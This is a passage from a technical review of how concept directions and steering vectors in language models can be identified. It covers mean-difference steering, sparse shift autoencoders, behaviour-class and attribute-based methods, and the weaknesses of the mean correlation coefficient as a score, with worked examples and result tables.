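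Rajendran and colleagues tested the theorem on artificial data with two to four concepts and three to eight hidden dimensions. They trained networks to distinguish each filtered dataset from the unfiltered one. A linear function of the learned values explained 94% to 99% of the variance in the true values. The mean correlation coefficient, a score from 0 to 1 for how well the learned coordinates match the concepts one to one, ranged from 0.86 to 0.98.

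### The argument for truthfulness vectors

The same paper applies the framework to making language models more truthful, but without using Theorem 1. Rajendran and colleagues assume that pretraining has recovered the hidden vectors up to a linear map, because the training data are so diverse. They then use pairs of true and false answers to the same question. They aim to explain Inference-Time Intervention, an existing method that adds the mean difference over such pairs to the outputs of selected attention heads, the parts of a transformer that pass information between tokens.

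They argue that each difference vector has a fixed part along the truth vector a and a variable part orthogonal to a. If the questions are diverse enough, the orthogonal parts are uncorrelated and average out, so the mean difference is parallel to a. They describe this as a heuristic and make no formal claim.

The argument fails in the running example even with perfect pairs. The vector for gender is its reading direction, (1, −1), and every clean gender pair has the difference vector (1, 0). This splits into

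(1, 0) = (0.5, −0.5) + (0.5, 0.5).

The second part is orthogonal to (1, −1), but averaging does not remove it because it is the same in every pair. Whether the mean difference is parallel to a also depends on the model's coordinates, which next-token training does not determine. The causal inner product of Park and colleagues could settle the choice of coordinates if its assumptions held.

In the running example, the mean difference, (1, 0), is a better steering vector than the framework's ideal one because it changes only gender. The ideal vector is a multiple of a, so it also lowers formality. Rajendran and colleagues guarantee only that concepts with vectors orthogonal to a stay fixed, and formality's vector is not orthogonal to a. Clean pairs justify steering with the mean difference because it need not be parallel to the reading direction.

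Rajendran and colleagues also proposed replacing the fixed vector with a weighted average of the differences that gives more weight to pairs resembling the current question. A matrix can compute this average efficiently, so they call the method steering matrices. They tested it on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model with the multiple-choice part of TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. The cross-entropy loss measures how well the steered model predicts ordinary web text, and the KL divergence measures how much steering changes its next-token probabilities.

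| Method | Strength | Accuracy | Cross-entropy loss | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | – | 25.7% | 2.16 | 0 |
| Random direction | 20 | 25.8% | 2.19 | 0.02 |
| Direction found without labels | 5 | 26.2% | 2.21 | 0.06 |
| Weights of a linear probe | 15 | 27.0% | 2.21 | 0.06 |
| Mean difference | 20 | 28.8% | 2.41 | 0.27 |
| Steering matrices | 15 | 29.5% | 2.61 | 0.41 |

Steering matrices improved accuracy over the mean difference by 0.7 percentage points, or about six questions. The loss rose by 0.25 with the mean difference and by 0.45 with steering matrices. These increases raised the model's perplexity, roughly the number of tokens it is choosing between at each step, by 28% and 57%. The methods with the largest gains in truthfulness also changed the model's other predictions the most. Because the steering strengths differ, the table does not show which direction would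 have the fewest side effects for the same gain. The results also do not test whether the mean difference is parallel to a.

### How steering vectors from real pairs behave

In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested mean-difference vectors on 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions about a model's behaviour and personality. They used a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. For each question, they added the vector with seven multipliers from −1.5 to 1.5 and measured how quickly the target answer's score rose relative to the other answer's as the multiplier increased. The effect varied widely between questions. In several datasets, the target answer's relative score fell instead of rising for almost half of the questions.

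Part of this variation depended on whether the target answer was labeled A or B. The researchers had assigned the letters at random, so each was the target equally often. The vector for accepting correction still worked better when the target was B, and the vector for self-awareness worked better when it was A. In datasets with yes-or-no answers, the variation also depended on whether the target was "yes" or "no".

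A vector that favoured the letter B would help the half of the questions with B as the target and harm the other half. Balancing the letters should remove this component from the average if it adds to the behaviour independently. The remaining dependence on the letter suggests that letter and behaviour interact, either in the activations that produce the vector or in the later layers that process it. Either way, the decomposition into separate columns is only approximate. Letters and yes-or-no answers explained much of the variation in some datasets, but in others most of it remained unexplained.

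How easily a behaviour can be steered seems to depend more on the dataset than on the model. The rank correlation between the two models' results over the 40 datasets was 0.77. This could be because some concepts are easier to represent linearly than others, or because both models received the same flawed pairs.

In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) looked for properties of the activations that predict successful steering. They studied 36 datasets with the same Llama model, using 250 pairs to compute each vector and 500 questions to test it. On average, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of the questions, ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets. Steering had a larger average effect and failed this way less often on datasets where the individual difference vectors agreed more closely with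 their mean. The same was true where the positive and negative activations were better separated along the steering vector, measured as the distance between their means in standard deviations.

The same study provides evidence of bias in real pairs. Braun and colleagues created seven versions of each dataset by varying the prompt. Some versions included the answer letter, some began with an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, and some began with five examples. Vectors for the same behaviour from different versions had cosines between 0.07 and 0.86. Sampling noise cannot explain these differences, because vectors from repeated samples of 200 to 500 pairs from the same version had cosines above 0.99 with each other.

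Some of the disagreement may come from where in the text the researchers recorded the activation. They recorded it after the answer when the prompt included an answer letter, and just before the answer when it didn't. But even the vectors from prompts with the letter had cosines as low as 0.25 with each other. At least some of the vectors must therefore contain systematic components that come from the prompt. No version was clearly better at steering than the others, so similar success in steering does not show that two vectors have the same direction.

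### Checking a set of pairs

A vector that changes the intended behaviour may still mix several concepts, as *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out. The paper's criteria for evidence that the vector corresponds to a single variable inside the model include transfer to other kinds of data and specific effects. Sood (2025), in *One Concept at a Time*, proposes checks on the pairs themselves and recommends giving up on a concept if its pairs fail them.

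The simplest check on the average difference is whether the pairs' difference vectors point in similar directions. Another is to split the pairs at random and compare the average vectors from the two halves. These checks can detect noise but not a bias that all pairs share. For example, if every pair raises formality by exactly half a unit, all the difference vectors equal (1.5, 0.5) and agree perfectly.

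Low agreement does not prove that the average is biased either. Suppose each difference vector is the sum of a behaviour component of length 1 and an orthogonal letter component of length 2, which points towards A in half of the pairs and towards B in the other half. The letter components cancel exactly in the mean, leaving the behaviour component, but each difference vector has a cosine of only 0.45 with that mean.

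The experiments in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* show that a vector that changes little as pairs are added does not necessarily steer better. For most of the 36 datasets, a vector from 150 pairs had a cosine above 0.95 with the vector from 500 pairs. When the prompts began with an instruction but did not include an answer, 10 pairs were enough to reach this level for most datasets, but these vectors did not steer better than the others. All the positive prompts in a dataset began with one instruction and all the negative prompts with another, so the vector included every difference between the two instructions, even those unrelated to the behaviour.

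**Effects on other concepts.** To find a shared bias, a researcher has to measure what else changes within the pairs. One way is to compare features of the texts, such as length, sentiment and topic. Sood suggests checking whether changes in these features correlate with the pairs' positions along the concept direction. That check can miss the most harmful case, because a feature that changes by the same amount in every pair can't correlate with position. Averaging the change in each feature is a more direct test because it estimates mⱼ in the bias term.

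Another way is to steer the model and measure behaviours that should stay the same. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) tabulates how steering each behaviour affects 67 behaviours as the steering strength increases. *SteeringSafety* (2025) examined 990 changes in safety-related measures other than the one being steered. Of these, 515 were harmful, 343 were beneficial and 132 were zero. The harmful changes were also larger, and accounted for 84% of the sum of squared changes.

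Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, studied a 1-billion-parameter Llama model that classified whether one statement follows from another or contradicts it. The model never classified a contradiction correctly. They computed a steering vector by subtracting the mean activation on failures from the mean activation on successes. These class means were unpaired, and success was almost perfectly confounded with the answer label. When they applied the vector only to contradictions, accuracy on them rose to 100%. When they applied it to problems that the model already solved, accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4%, because the model now labeled valid conclusions as contradictions. The vector had mostly captured the label. Tests on unrelated subjects would not have revealed this side effect, since their answers do not use the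 same labels.

Comparing the vectors for several concepts can also reveal a component they share. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) computed vectors for different types of error in medical reasoning. For one type, only 12% of the vector's squared length was specific to that type, and the rest lay along the average of all the vectors. When the same incorrect answers were grouped at random, the specific share averaged 37%, so the vector for that type of error was less distinct than those for arbitrary groups typically were.

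A vector should also work on texts that differ from the pairs that produced it. Tan and colleagues tested this by applying vectors from the original prompts to prompts with added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. The rank correlation between the effects with and without the instructions was 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. Steering was weaker on average with the new prompts, and it transferred less well when the instructions had changed the model's behaviour more. This is a problem in practice, because people often want to steer a model towards behaviour it does not normally show.

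Researchers can also compute a separate vector for each domain and compare them. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) did so for vectors meant to make a model's written reasoning reflect how it reached its answer. In a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, the vectors for three types of cue in the prompt had pairwise cosines of 0.49 to 0.82, while the vector for a fourth type did not align with them. In smaller models, the vectors did not align consistently. The vectors came from different layers, so a low cosine may partly reflect the choice of layer.

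Disagreement between domains can help correct a bias. Suppose the gender pairs raise formality by half a unit in emails and lower it by half a unit in stories. The two mean differences are (1.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5), which are 63 degrees apart. Their average is (1, 0), the steering direction for gender. Subtracting the second from the first gives (1, 1), the steering direction for formality. With more concepts and domains, a regression of the difference vectors on the measured changes recovers each concept's steering direction. The regression requires labels for every concept that changes, and these changes must vary independently across the pairs. If formality always rises by half a unit when gender rises by one, the pairs determine only the combined vector (1.5, 0.5), not the separate directions for gender and formality.

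## Pairs that differ in several unknown concepts

Regression can separate the concepts in a set of pairs only if someone has labelled every change. Work in causal representation learning shows that the labels are unnecessary under certain conditions. The main condition is that each pair leaves some concepts unchanged, and that these concepts differ from pair to pair.

### Sparse changes as a source of information

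The 2020 theorem of Locatello and colleagues already used unlabeled pairs, but it required independent factors and a known number of differences per pair. Ahuja, Hartford and Bengio (2022) also studied pairs in which only a few latent variables change. Brehmer, de Haan and colleagues (2022) used observations from before and after a random, unknown intervention. According to *Concept Modulation Models* (Yi, Lu and colleagues, 2026), this recovers the causal structure as well as the latent variables. Lachapelle, Deleu and colleagues (2023) started instead from a set of prediction tasks that each depend on only a few latent variables. Joshi and colleagues adapted this argument to language models by replacing the few variables that matter for a task with the few concepts that change in a pair.

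### The sparse shift autoencoder

An ordinary sparse autoencoder turns a single activation into a list of numbers, the code, and reconstructs the activation from it. The sparse shift autoencoder (SSAE) of Joshi and colleagues instead takes the difference vector Δ between the final embeddings of two texts. In one of their examples, "pretty pink round matte frame" and "ugly grey round metallic frame" have the same shape and object but differ in three concepts. The shared concepts cancel in the subtraction, so the code only has to describe the changes.

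The encoder and the decoder are both affine, meaning that each consists of a matrix and constants:

u = W_e(Δ − b_d) + b_e and Δ̂ = W_d u + b_d.

The code u estimates how much each concept changed, and each column of W_d is a candidate steering vector. Training minimizes the average squared error between Δ and its reconstruction Δ̂ while keeping the average number of non-zero entries in u at or below a limit β.

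Let V be the set of concepts that change in at least one pair, and let δ list their changes in a given pair. The theory rests on four assumptions:

1. The linear representation hypothesis, z = Ac, holds. The difference vector is then A_V δ, where A_V contains only the columns of A for the concepts in V.
2. The columns of A_V are linearly independent. This limits the number of varying concepts to the number of dimensions, but a model can represent any number of further concepts that stay fixed within every pair.
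3. The changes δ span the whole space of varying concepts. This fails if formality always rises by exactly half as much as gender, for example.
4. The changes are diverse in two ways. For any two concepts in V, some pairs change the first while leaving the second fixed. In addition, among pairs that change the same set of concepts, the sizes of the changes have a continuous joint distribution, so an exact ratio between two of them has probability zero.

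The concepts can still be correlated. For example, a large change in gender may usually come with a large change in formality, as long as the relationship is not exact. Allowing this correlation is an advantage over the theorem of Locatello and colleagues.

### What reconstruction alone determines

Proposition 1 of Joshi and colleagues describes the result of training without the sparsity limit. Under the first three assumptions, the decoder matrix is

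W_d = A_V L

for some unknown invertible matrix L. The code is then L⁻¹δ, so the method identifies the changes linearly.

The proof leaves out the constants b_d and b_e. Perfect reconstruction is possible with A_V as the decoder and its pseudo-inverse as the encoder. Every optimal solution must therefore reconstruct perfectly, so W_d W_e A_V δ = A_V δ for every change δ in the data. Since the changes span the space, W_d W_e A_V = A_V. The columns of A_V are independent, so the square matrix W_e A_V must be invertible, and L is its inverse.

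These decoder columns are not yet usable as steering vectors, because adding one to an embedding can change every concept in V. Column k equals the sum of L_jk a_j over all the varying concepts j. For gender and formality, the learned columns could be a₁ + a₂ and a₁ − a₂, which reconstruct every pair as well as the correct columns do. Separating the concepts would require, for each one, pairs that change only that concept, and the method is meant to avoid this supervision.

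### How sparsity removes the mixture

Suppose each pair changes exactly two of three concepts (gender, formality and language). The three possible combinations are equally common, and the sizes of the changes vary continuously. No pair isolates a concept, so no single difference vector is a steering direction for just one concept.

The correct code is (δ₁, δ₂, δ₃). A competing code, (δ₁ + δ₂, δ₂, δ₃), replaces the first entry with the sum of the first two. It reconstructs every pair perfectly with the decoder columns a₁, a₂ − a₁ and a₃. The table lists the number of non-zero entries in each code.

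| Concepts that change | Correct code | Mixed code |
|---|---|---|
| Gender and formality | 2 | 2 |
| Gender and language | 2 | 2 |
| Formality and language | 2 | 3 |
| Average | 2 | 7/3 |

With β = 2, the mixed code violates the constraint. Excluding this code matters for steering because the second column of its decoder raises formality by one unit but also lowers gender by one unit.

Every other mixture also fails. Each concept changes in two thirds of the pairs, but at least one of any two concepts changes in every pair. An entry that combines two concepts is therefore non-zero in all pairs instead of two thirds of them, which raises the average to at least 7/3. Any limit of at least 2 but below 7/3 would give the correct answer.

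Proposition 2 generalizes this. Under all four assumptions, if β equals the true average number of changed concepts, each decoder column is a multiple of one concept's steering direction. The order, signs and lengths of the columns remain arbitrary. The proof, which Joshi and colleagues take largely from Lachapelle and colleagues, has three steps:

- An entry of the code is non-zero whenever at least one of the concepts it combines has changed. Continuous sizes rule out exact cancellation.
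- Because L is invertible, each concept can be matched with a different entry that includes it. That entry is non-zero at least as often as the concept changes.
- The average can stay within β only if each entry is non-zero exactly as often as its matched concept changes. When that concept stays fixed, all the others in the entry must stay fixed too. The fourth assumption says that every other concept sometimes changes in such pairs, so the entry can contain only the matched concept.

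A practitioner still has to find out what each column means. Joshi and colleagues suggest adding the columns to the model one at a time and reading the text it generates.

### Concepts that change together

Now suppose that gender and formality always change together. Half the pairs change both, and the other half change only language. The correct code has an average of 1.5 non-zero entries. The mixed code (δ₁ + δ₂, δ₂, δ₃) has the same average, because δ₁ + δ₂ is non-zero only when δ₂ is, so sparsity does not distinguish the two codes. The SSAE can still recover the steering direction for language, but it recovers only the plane containing the directions for gender and formality. If the changes in gender and formality also have a fixed ratio, the third assumption fails and only one line in that plane is recoverable, as with the biased average.

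A one-sided dependence is less harmful. If formality never changes without gender, but gender sometimes changes alone, the proof still guarantees a clean column for gender. The column for formality can contain any amount of gender, because no pair changes formality alone. The guarantee for gender would be useful for imperfect counterfactual pairs, where the side effect may never occur without the intended change.

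The fourth assumption even allows pairs in which all but one of the concepts change, but the correct code may then be only slightly sparser than one that mixes concepts. If 99 of 100 concepts change in every pair, and each concept is equally likely to be the unchanged one, the correct code has 99 non-zero entries on average. Mixing one concept into another raises this average to 99.01. No finite sample would reliably show such a small difference when the reconstruction is imperfect.

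This limits Joshi and colleagues' claim that researchers can make pairs by sampling any two texts from a dataset. Two random sentences from an encyclopedia differ in subject, length, syntax and much else. The concepts that vary across such a dataset may well outnumber the dimensions of the embedding, which would violate the second assumption. The method is easier to justify when somebody has edited one text into the other, even carelessly.

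### Ordinary sparse autoencoders

Joshi and colleagues deny a similar guarantee to ordinary sparse autoencoders, which also use sparsity, because a single activation contains every concept in the text and there may be far more concepts than dimensions. Classical results on sparse coding handle this case by restricting the geometry of the columns, with conditions such as the restricted isometry property, which requires every small set of columns to be nearly orthogonal. Concepts such as truthfulness and harmlessness may well violate this property. A simple encoder may also fail to find the best sparse code even when the decoder is correct.

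*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) narrows this contrast by proving that ordinary sparse autoencoders are nearly identifiable under an approximate version of the restricted isometry property. Nearly identifiable means that repeated training on the same distribution gives nearly the same columns and codes. The paper also shows that high cosine similarity between columns does not guarantee similar codes. The guarantee for ordinary autoencoders depends on the angles between concept directions, while the guarantee for those trained on pairs depends on which concepts change within the pairs. Researchers can influence the second condition more easily because they can choose the pairs.

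The SSAE theorem is consistent with Venkatesh and Kurapath's negative result. Their result concerns what can be learned from steering behaviour, but the SSAE also uses the activations on both members of each pair. They also did not test whether a sparsity requirement could restore identifiability.

### Recovery of known concepts

Joshi and colleagues first tested the method on artificial data that satisfied the assumptions. They changed a random selection of concepts by continuous amounts and multiplied the changes by a dense matrix. With three concepts and at most two changes per pair, as in the example above, the SSAE reached a mean correlation coefficient (MCC) of 0.999, compared with 0.873 for an affine baseline. With ten concepts and at most seven changes, the SSAE scored 0.993 and the baseline 0.769.

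They then used final-layer embeddings from Gemma-2-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters. Four datasets consist of about 100 to 200 word pairs each. The first number in a dataset's name is the number of concepts that vary across the pairs, and the second is the largest number that change within one pair:

- LANG(1,1) translates the names of household objects between English and French.
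- GENDER(1,1) contains pairs such as "king" and "queen".
- BINARY(2,2) contains equal numbers of pairs that change gender, language or both.
- CORR(2,1) mixes English–French and English–German pairs. These two changes are not causally separable in the sense of Park and colleagues.

The other four datasets are existing benchmarks, including Bias in Bios, a dataset of short biographies. GemmaScope is a collection of sparse autoencoders that Google trained on a large amount of text. The researchers trained three other types (TopK, ReLU and JumpReLU) themselves. The linear probe is the only method in the table with access to concept labels.

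| Dataset | SSAE | GemmaScope | TopK | ReLU | JumpReLU | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LANG(1,1) | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| GENDER(1,1) | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| BINARY(2,2) | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| CORR(2,1) | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 1.00 |
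| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.90 |
| Bias in Bios | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.97 |

The SSAE scored highest of the unsupervised methods on every dataset. Its largest lead was on CORR(2,1), where it scored 0.90 and GemmaScope scored 0.58. Its lead on refusal was 0.01, well within its standard deviation of 0.04. The supervised probe scored higher than the SSAE on all four real datasets, by 0.02 on TruthfulQA and by almost 0.3 on sycophancy and refusal. These results give little reason to use an unsupervised method when labels are available.

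Only part of the table tests the theory of multi-concept pairs. In LANG(1,1), GENDER(1,1) and TruthfulQA, a single concept varies, so the unknown matrix L is a number. Proposition 1 then already gives the strict form of identifiability, and sparsity adds nothing. The pairs in CORR(2,1) change one concept each, so the task is to sort them into two kinds. BINARY(2,2) is the only word dataset in which some pairs change two concepts, and there the SSAE's advantage over GemmaScope was 0.05. The data also contain some errors. One of the eight example pairs that the paper prints for CORR(2,1) is "headmaster" and "headmistress", which differ in gender and not in language.

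The SSAE's large advantage on CORR(2,1) also depends on the model. With embeddings from the much smaller Pythia-70M, the SSAE scored 0.71 and an existing sparse autoencoder for that model scored 0.70. The sparse autoencoders trained for the study scored between 0.52 and 0.55. On sycophancy, the SSAE had the lowest score, 0.43 compared with 0.49 for the existing autoencoder.

### Steering with the recovered directions

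Joshi and colleagues measured steering accuracy as the cosine similarity between the steered embedding and the target embedding, using held-out pairs that differ in one concept. Methods with a higher MCC generally steered more accurately. The SSAE had its clearest advantage on BINARY(2,2) and CORR(2,1).

They also tested whether an English→French direction learned from words for occupations, in BINARY(2,2) or CORR(2,1), transfers to words for household objects. The SSAE directions transferred well, while those from ordinary sparse autoencoders did no better than simple baselines. This fits the idea that a direction for one concept should transfer better than one that mixes several concepts. But the change was modest, from one list of nouns to another in the same two languages, so the test does not show that a direction learned from single words works on whole texts.

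A final experiment used Bias in Bios to change the gender of people in generated text. Training was unsupervised, but the researchers used the gender labels to choose the decoder column that correlated best with them. They added this column to the last token's activation in the final layer of Gemma and generated three continuations per prompt at each steering strength. For a prompt about a physicist working late, all three unsteered continuations used mostly male words. At strength 1, one of the three used mostly female words, and at strength 2 all three did. Across all prompts, the SSAE vector produced female pronouns at lower strengths than a GemmaScope vector did.

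Some continuations show that the vector did not simply change the gender of the person described. At strength 1, an executive walked into the boardroom and "sheathed her knife in the corner", and the text continued with "He paused". At strength 5, one continuation about the physicist began with "sheathe" and then described a man, and another switched to Japanese, starting with the word for "she". The vector likely raises the probability of the token "she", which can also begin "sheathed". An intervention on the final layer would be expected to have this effect because it acts directly on the odds of the next token.

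### Larger encoders

The theorem assumes that the code has exactly one entry for each varying concept. Nobody knows this number for real text, so Joshi and colleagues made the code as large as the embedding in their experiments on language models. They also compared these larger codes with codes of the correct size. The correctly sized codes had an MCC of 0.99 on the four word datasets and 0.93 on TruthfulQA. The larger codes had an MCC of 0.70 to 0.76 on the word datasets and 0.69 on TruthfulQA, but their steering vectors had higher cosine similarities on every dataset. In the main table, the larger codes scored about 0.9 on the same word datasets, so only the comparison within this experiment is meaningful.

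Accurate steering therefore doesn't require a high MCC. One possible reason is that a larger code can have a separate entry for each combination of concepts. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of pairs that change gender, language or both, and every change has size 1. A code with three entries can use one for gender alone, one for language alone and one for both. Each pair then needs only one non-zero entry, compared with an average of 4/3 for the correct code with two entries. The decoder still contains the exact steering directions for gender and language. But the gender entry is zero in half of the pairs where gender changes, so its correlation with the true change in gender is only 0.71 if both orders of each change are equally common.

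This explanation is incomplete, since the MCC also fell on datasets where only one concept varied. Joshi and colleagues say it is unclear whether the larger codes mix concepts more. The MCC also has other weaknesses as a measure of recovery.

### Other gaps between theorem and practice

Gender and language in the word pairs have two values each, while the fourth assumption requires changes of continuously varying size. BINARY(2,2) shows why this matters. The paper prints four examples of pairs that change both concepts, including "Widow"/"Veuf" and "Taureau"/"Cow". In all four, the English word is female and the French word is male. Let a₁ be the male→female direction and a₂ the English→French direction. If every such pair followed this pattern and all changes had size 1, a decoder with the columns a₁ and a₂ − a₁ would be as good as the correct one:

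| Concepts that change | Entries with columns a₁ and a₂ | Entries with columns a₁ and a₂ − a₁ |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 1 | 1 |
| Language | 1 | 2 |
| Both | 2 | 1 |
| Average | 4/3 | 4/3 |

The second steering vector would then change an English word for a woman into a French word for a man. With continuous sizes, the two changes would almost never cancel, and the average for the mixed decoder would rise to 5/3. Pairs that combine the changes in the other direction, such as "king" and "reine", would also break the tie. Real embedding differences vary somewhat from word to word, which may help, but the theorem does not give the amount of variation needed.

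When a change is fixed, the constant b_d can also reproduce it without the code. If every pair goes from English to French and has the same difference vector, b_d can equal that vector. The reconstruction is then perfect with a code of zeros, so the decoder column can be anything. Continuous changes rule this out, because a constant cannot reproduce differences of varying size.

The sparsity limit β is also unknown, because Proposition 2 sets it to the true average number of concepts that differ in a pair. If β is too low, the network can't reconstruct the data, and if it is too high, the network can learn mixtures of concepts. Joshi and colleagues choose β by training with several random seeds and preferring settings for which the resulting codes agree. In their tests on two datasets, codes that agreed tended to have a high MCC. But agreement is evidence only for statistical identifiability,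 since every run could learn the same mixture.

The most consequential change is probably to the measure of sparsity. Gradient methods can't directly minimize the number of non-zero entries, so the implementation limits the sum of their absolute values (the L1 norm) instead. It also scales the decoder columns to length 1, so that the network can't meet this limit by shrinking the code and enlarging the decoder. Unlike the count, the resulting measure depends on the lengths of the concept vectors and the angles between them.

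Models 2 and 3 of the running example make the same predictions, but the steering directions for gender and formality are orthogonal in Model 2 and almost parallel in Model 3. Suppose a third of the pairs change only gender, a third change only formality and a third change both, and the sizes of the changes are independent and normally distributed with variance 1. The next table compares the correct decoder with a mixed one, without the input normalization that Joshi and colleagues also apply. One column of the mixed decoder points along the gender direction, and the other points along the formality direction minus the gender direction.

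| | Correct decoder | Mixed decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Average non-zero entries, both models | 1.33 | 1.67 |
| Average L1 norm, Model 2 | 1.06 | 1.66 |
| Average L1 norm, Model 3 | 10.7 | 9.6 |

The count is lower for the correct decoder in both models. The L1 norm is lower for the correct decoder in Model 2 but lower for the mixture in Model 3, because two nearly parallel columns need large entries to describe changes that partly cancel. The SSAE theorem avoids geometric conditions on the concept directions, as Joshi and colleagues say, but the L1 version needs the directions to be far enough apart, which next-token training does not guarantee.

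### Behaviour labels instead of pairs

Sparse changes can also be found without pairs. *Causal Differentiating Concepts* (Goyal, Daumé and colleagues, 2025) starts from single texts and sorts them by how the model responds. In the main example, a model is given a biography and predicts whether the person earns a six-figure salary. The answer is yes for high-income occupations and no for low-income ones, and for medium-income ones it depends on gender. Two concepts explain the resulting four classes of behaviour.

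A concept is causal differentiating for two classes if moving a text from one class to the other requires changing that concept and, for some texts, changing it alone is enough. Gender is causal differentiating for the two medium-income classes, and occupation is for the high-income and low-income classes. The theory assumes that the probability of each class follows a softmax formula that is linear in the concepts, and that every concept is causal differentiating for some pair of classes.

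Under the first assumption, which requires more classes than concepts, the concepts can be recovered up to an affine map, by an argument like that of Roeder and colleagues. The second assumption reduces the ambiguity to order and scale. In practice, the method trains a small network on top of the language model to predict the class from a few coordinates. It also searches the data for approximate counterfactual pairs, which are texts from two classes whose coordinates differ in only one entry, so nobody has to write the pairs.

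Goyal and colleagues tested their method on 20,000 real biographies with simulated answers, so that they knew the true concepts. Using representations from Llama-3.1-8B, the method had an MCC of 0.81. The same approach without the search for sparse changes scored 0.54, and features from existing sparse autoencoders scored 0.51. The full set of 32,000 autoencoder features contained nearly all the information about the two concepts, but the two features that best predicted the behaviour contained much less. The researchers suggest that the autoencoder features may be finer-grained than the concepts. The comparison somewhat favours their method, because they chose its settings by measuring how well it separated the true concepts on validation data, which someone studying an unknown behaviour could not do.

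Goyal and colleagues also applied the method to refusals, using 500 harmful prompts, 500 harmless ones and 500 that only seem harmful. They sorted the prompts into three classes by the model's probability of refusing. The network separated the three kinds of prompt along two coordinates, which the researchers interpret as harmfulness and topic. The true concepts aren't known, so this interpretation can't be checked against them. The method doesn't produce steering vectors, because a nonlinear network computes the coordinates. The researchers leave steering to future work.

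### Attributes that shift whole distributions

The concept modulation models of Yi and colleagues need neither pairs nor behaviour labels, but they do need to know the conditions that produced each group of texts. An attribute a, such as an intervention or an instruction in the prompt, changes the distribution of the concepts c, and an unknown function turns the concepts into an observation. In their running example, the density of the concepts is

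p(c | a) ∝ q(c) exp(f(a)·c),

where f is also unknown, while q is the same in all the models that the theory compares. The theory compares two attributes through the logarithm of the ratio of their densities, which removes q:

log [p(c | a) / p(c | a₀)] = [f(a) − f(a₀)]·c + constant.

The same cancellation occurs in Rajendran and colleagues' argument for filtered datasets. If the vectors f(a) − f(a₀) for the observed attributes span the concept space, the data identify the concepts up to an invertible affine map. With a baseline and one attribute that shifts only gender, the data identify only gender, up to scale and a constant. Adding a second attribute that shifts both gender and formality would make the vectors span both concepts, but each recovered concept could still be a mixture of the two. Separating them requires further assumptions, such as that the concepts are independent given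 the attribute.

Unlike the SSAE, the framework also addresses when data from some conditions determine the distributions in others. Suppose ten attributes can each be present or absent, and their effects on the log density add up. Observing the baseline and each attribute alone, 11 conditions in total, then determines the distributions for all 1,024 combinations. If pairs of attributes can also interact, 56 conditions are enough. Without some structure of this kind, an unseen attribute could have any effect.

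The theory does not cover clean counterfactual edits, which Yi and colleagues leave to future work. It requires every combination of concept values to remain possible under every attribute. An instruction that only makes texts more likely to be about women meets this requirement, but a clean edit that makes every text about a woman does not, because the log ratio is then undefined for texts about men.

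| Approach | Data | What the theory recovers |
|---|---|---|
| SSAE (Joshi and colleagues) | Pairs that differ in some concepts but not all, without labels | Each varying concept's steering direction, up to order and scale |
| Causal differentiating concepts (Goyal and colleagues) | Single texts with the class of the model's behaviour | The values of the concepts that separate the classes, up to order and scale |
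| Concept modulation models (Yi and colleagues) | Groups of texts under several known attributes | In the running example, the concepts up to an affine map; with more structure, the distributions for unseen attributes |

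## How recovery of a direction is tested

After finding a vector for a concept, a researcher still needs evidence that it is the right one. The most direct evidence comes from data in which the true value of every concept is known. Researchers rarely have such data for concepts like sycophancy, so they usually judge a vector by how it changes the generated text or how strongly it affects later layers.

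### Scores against known concepts

The usual score is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, reviewed 62 papers on causal representation learning and related methods and found that 25 relied on the MCC, more than on any other score. To calculate it, a researcher takes the absolute correlation between every known concept and every learned coordinate, matches each concept with a different coordinate so that the matched correlations have the largest possible sum, and averages them.

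Suppose gender (c₁) and formality (c₂) are uncorrelated and each have variance 1, and a method learns the coordinates

u₁ = c₁ + 0.5c₂ and u₂ = 0.5c₁ + c₂.

Gender has a correlation of 0.89 with u₁ and 0.45 with u₂, while formality has a correlation of 0.45 with u₁ and 0.89 with u₂. The best matching assigns gender to u₁ and formality to u₂, so the MCC is 0.89. But raising u₁ by one unit while holding u₂ fixed raises gender by 1.33 units and lowers formality by 0.67. A steering vector based on u₁ would therefore lower formality by half a unit for every unit it raises gender.

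The same two coordinates score higher if the concepts are correlated in the test data:

| Correlation between gender and formality | MCC | Correlation of gender with u₂ | Formality change per unit of gender when steering u₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.89 | 0.45 | −0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.76 | −0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.95 | −0.5 |

Joshi, Saulus and colleagues prove that the MCC of such a mixture approaches 1 as the correlation between the concepts approaches 1, even though the mixture does not change. For correlated concepts they recommend R², the share of the variance in the concepts that a regression on the learned coordinates explains. R² doesn't have this problem, but it only tests linear identifiability, so it would be 1 in every row of the table. For steering, it is more useful to balance the test data so that the concepts are uncorrelated, as in the first row.

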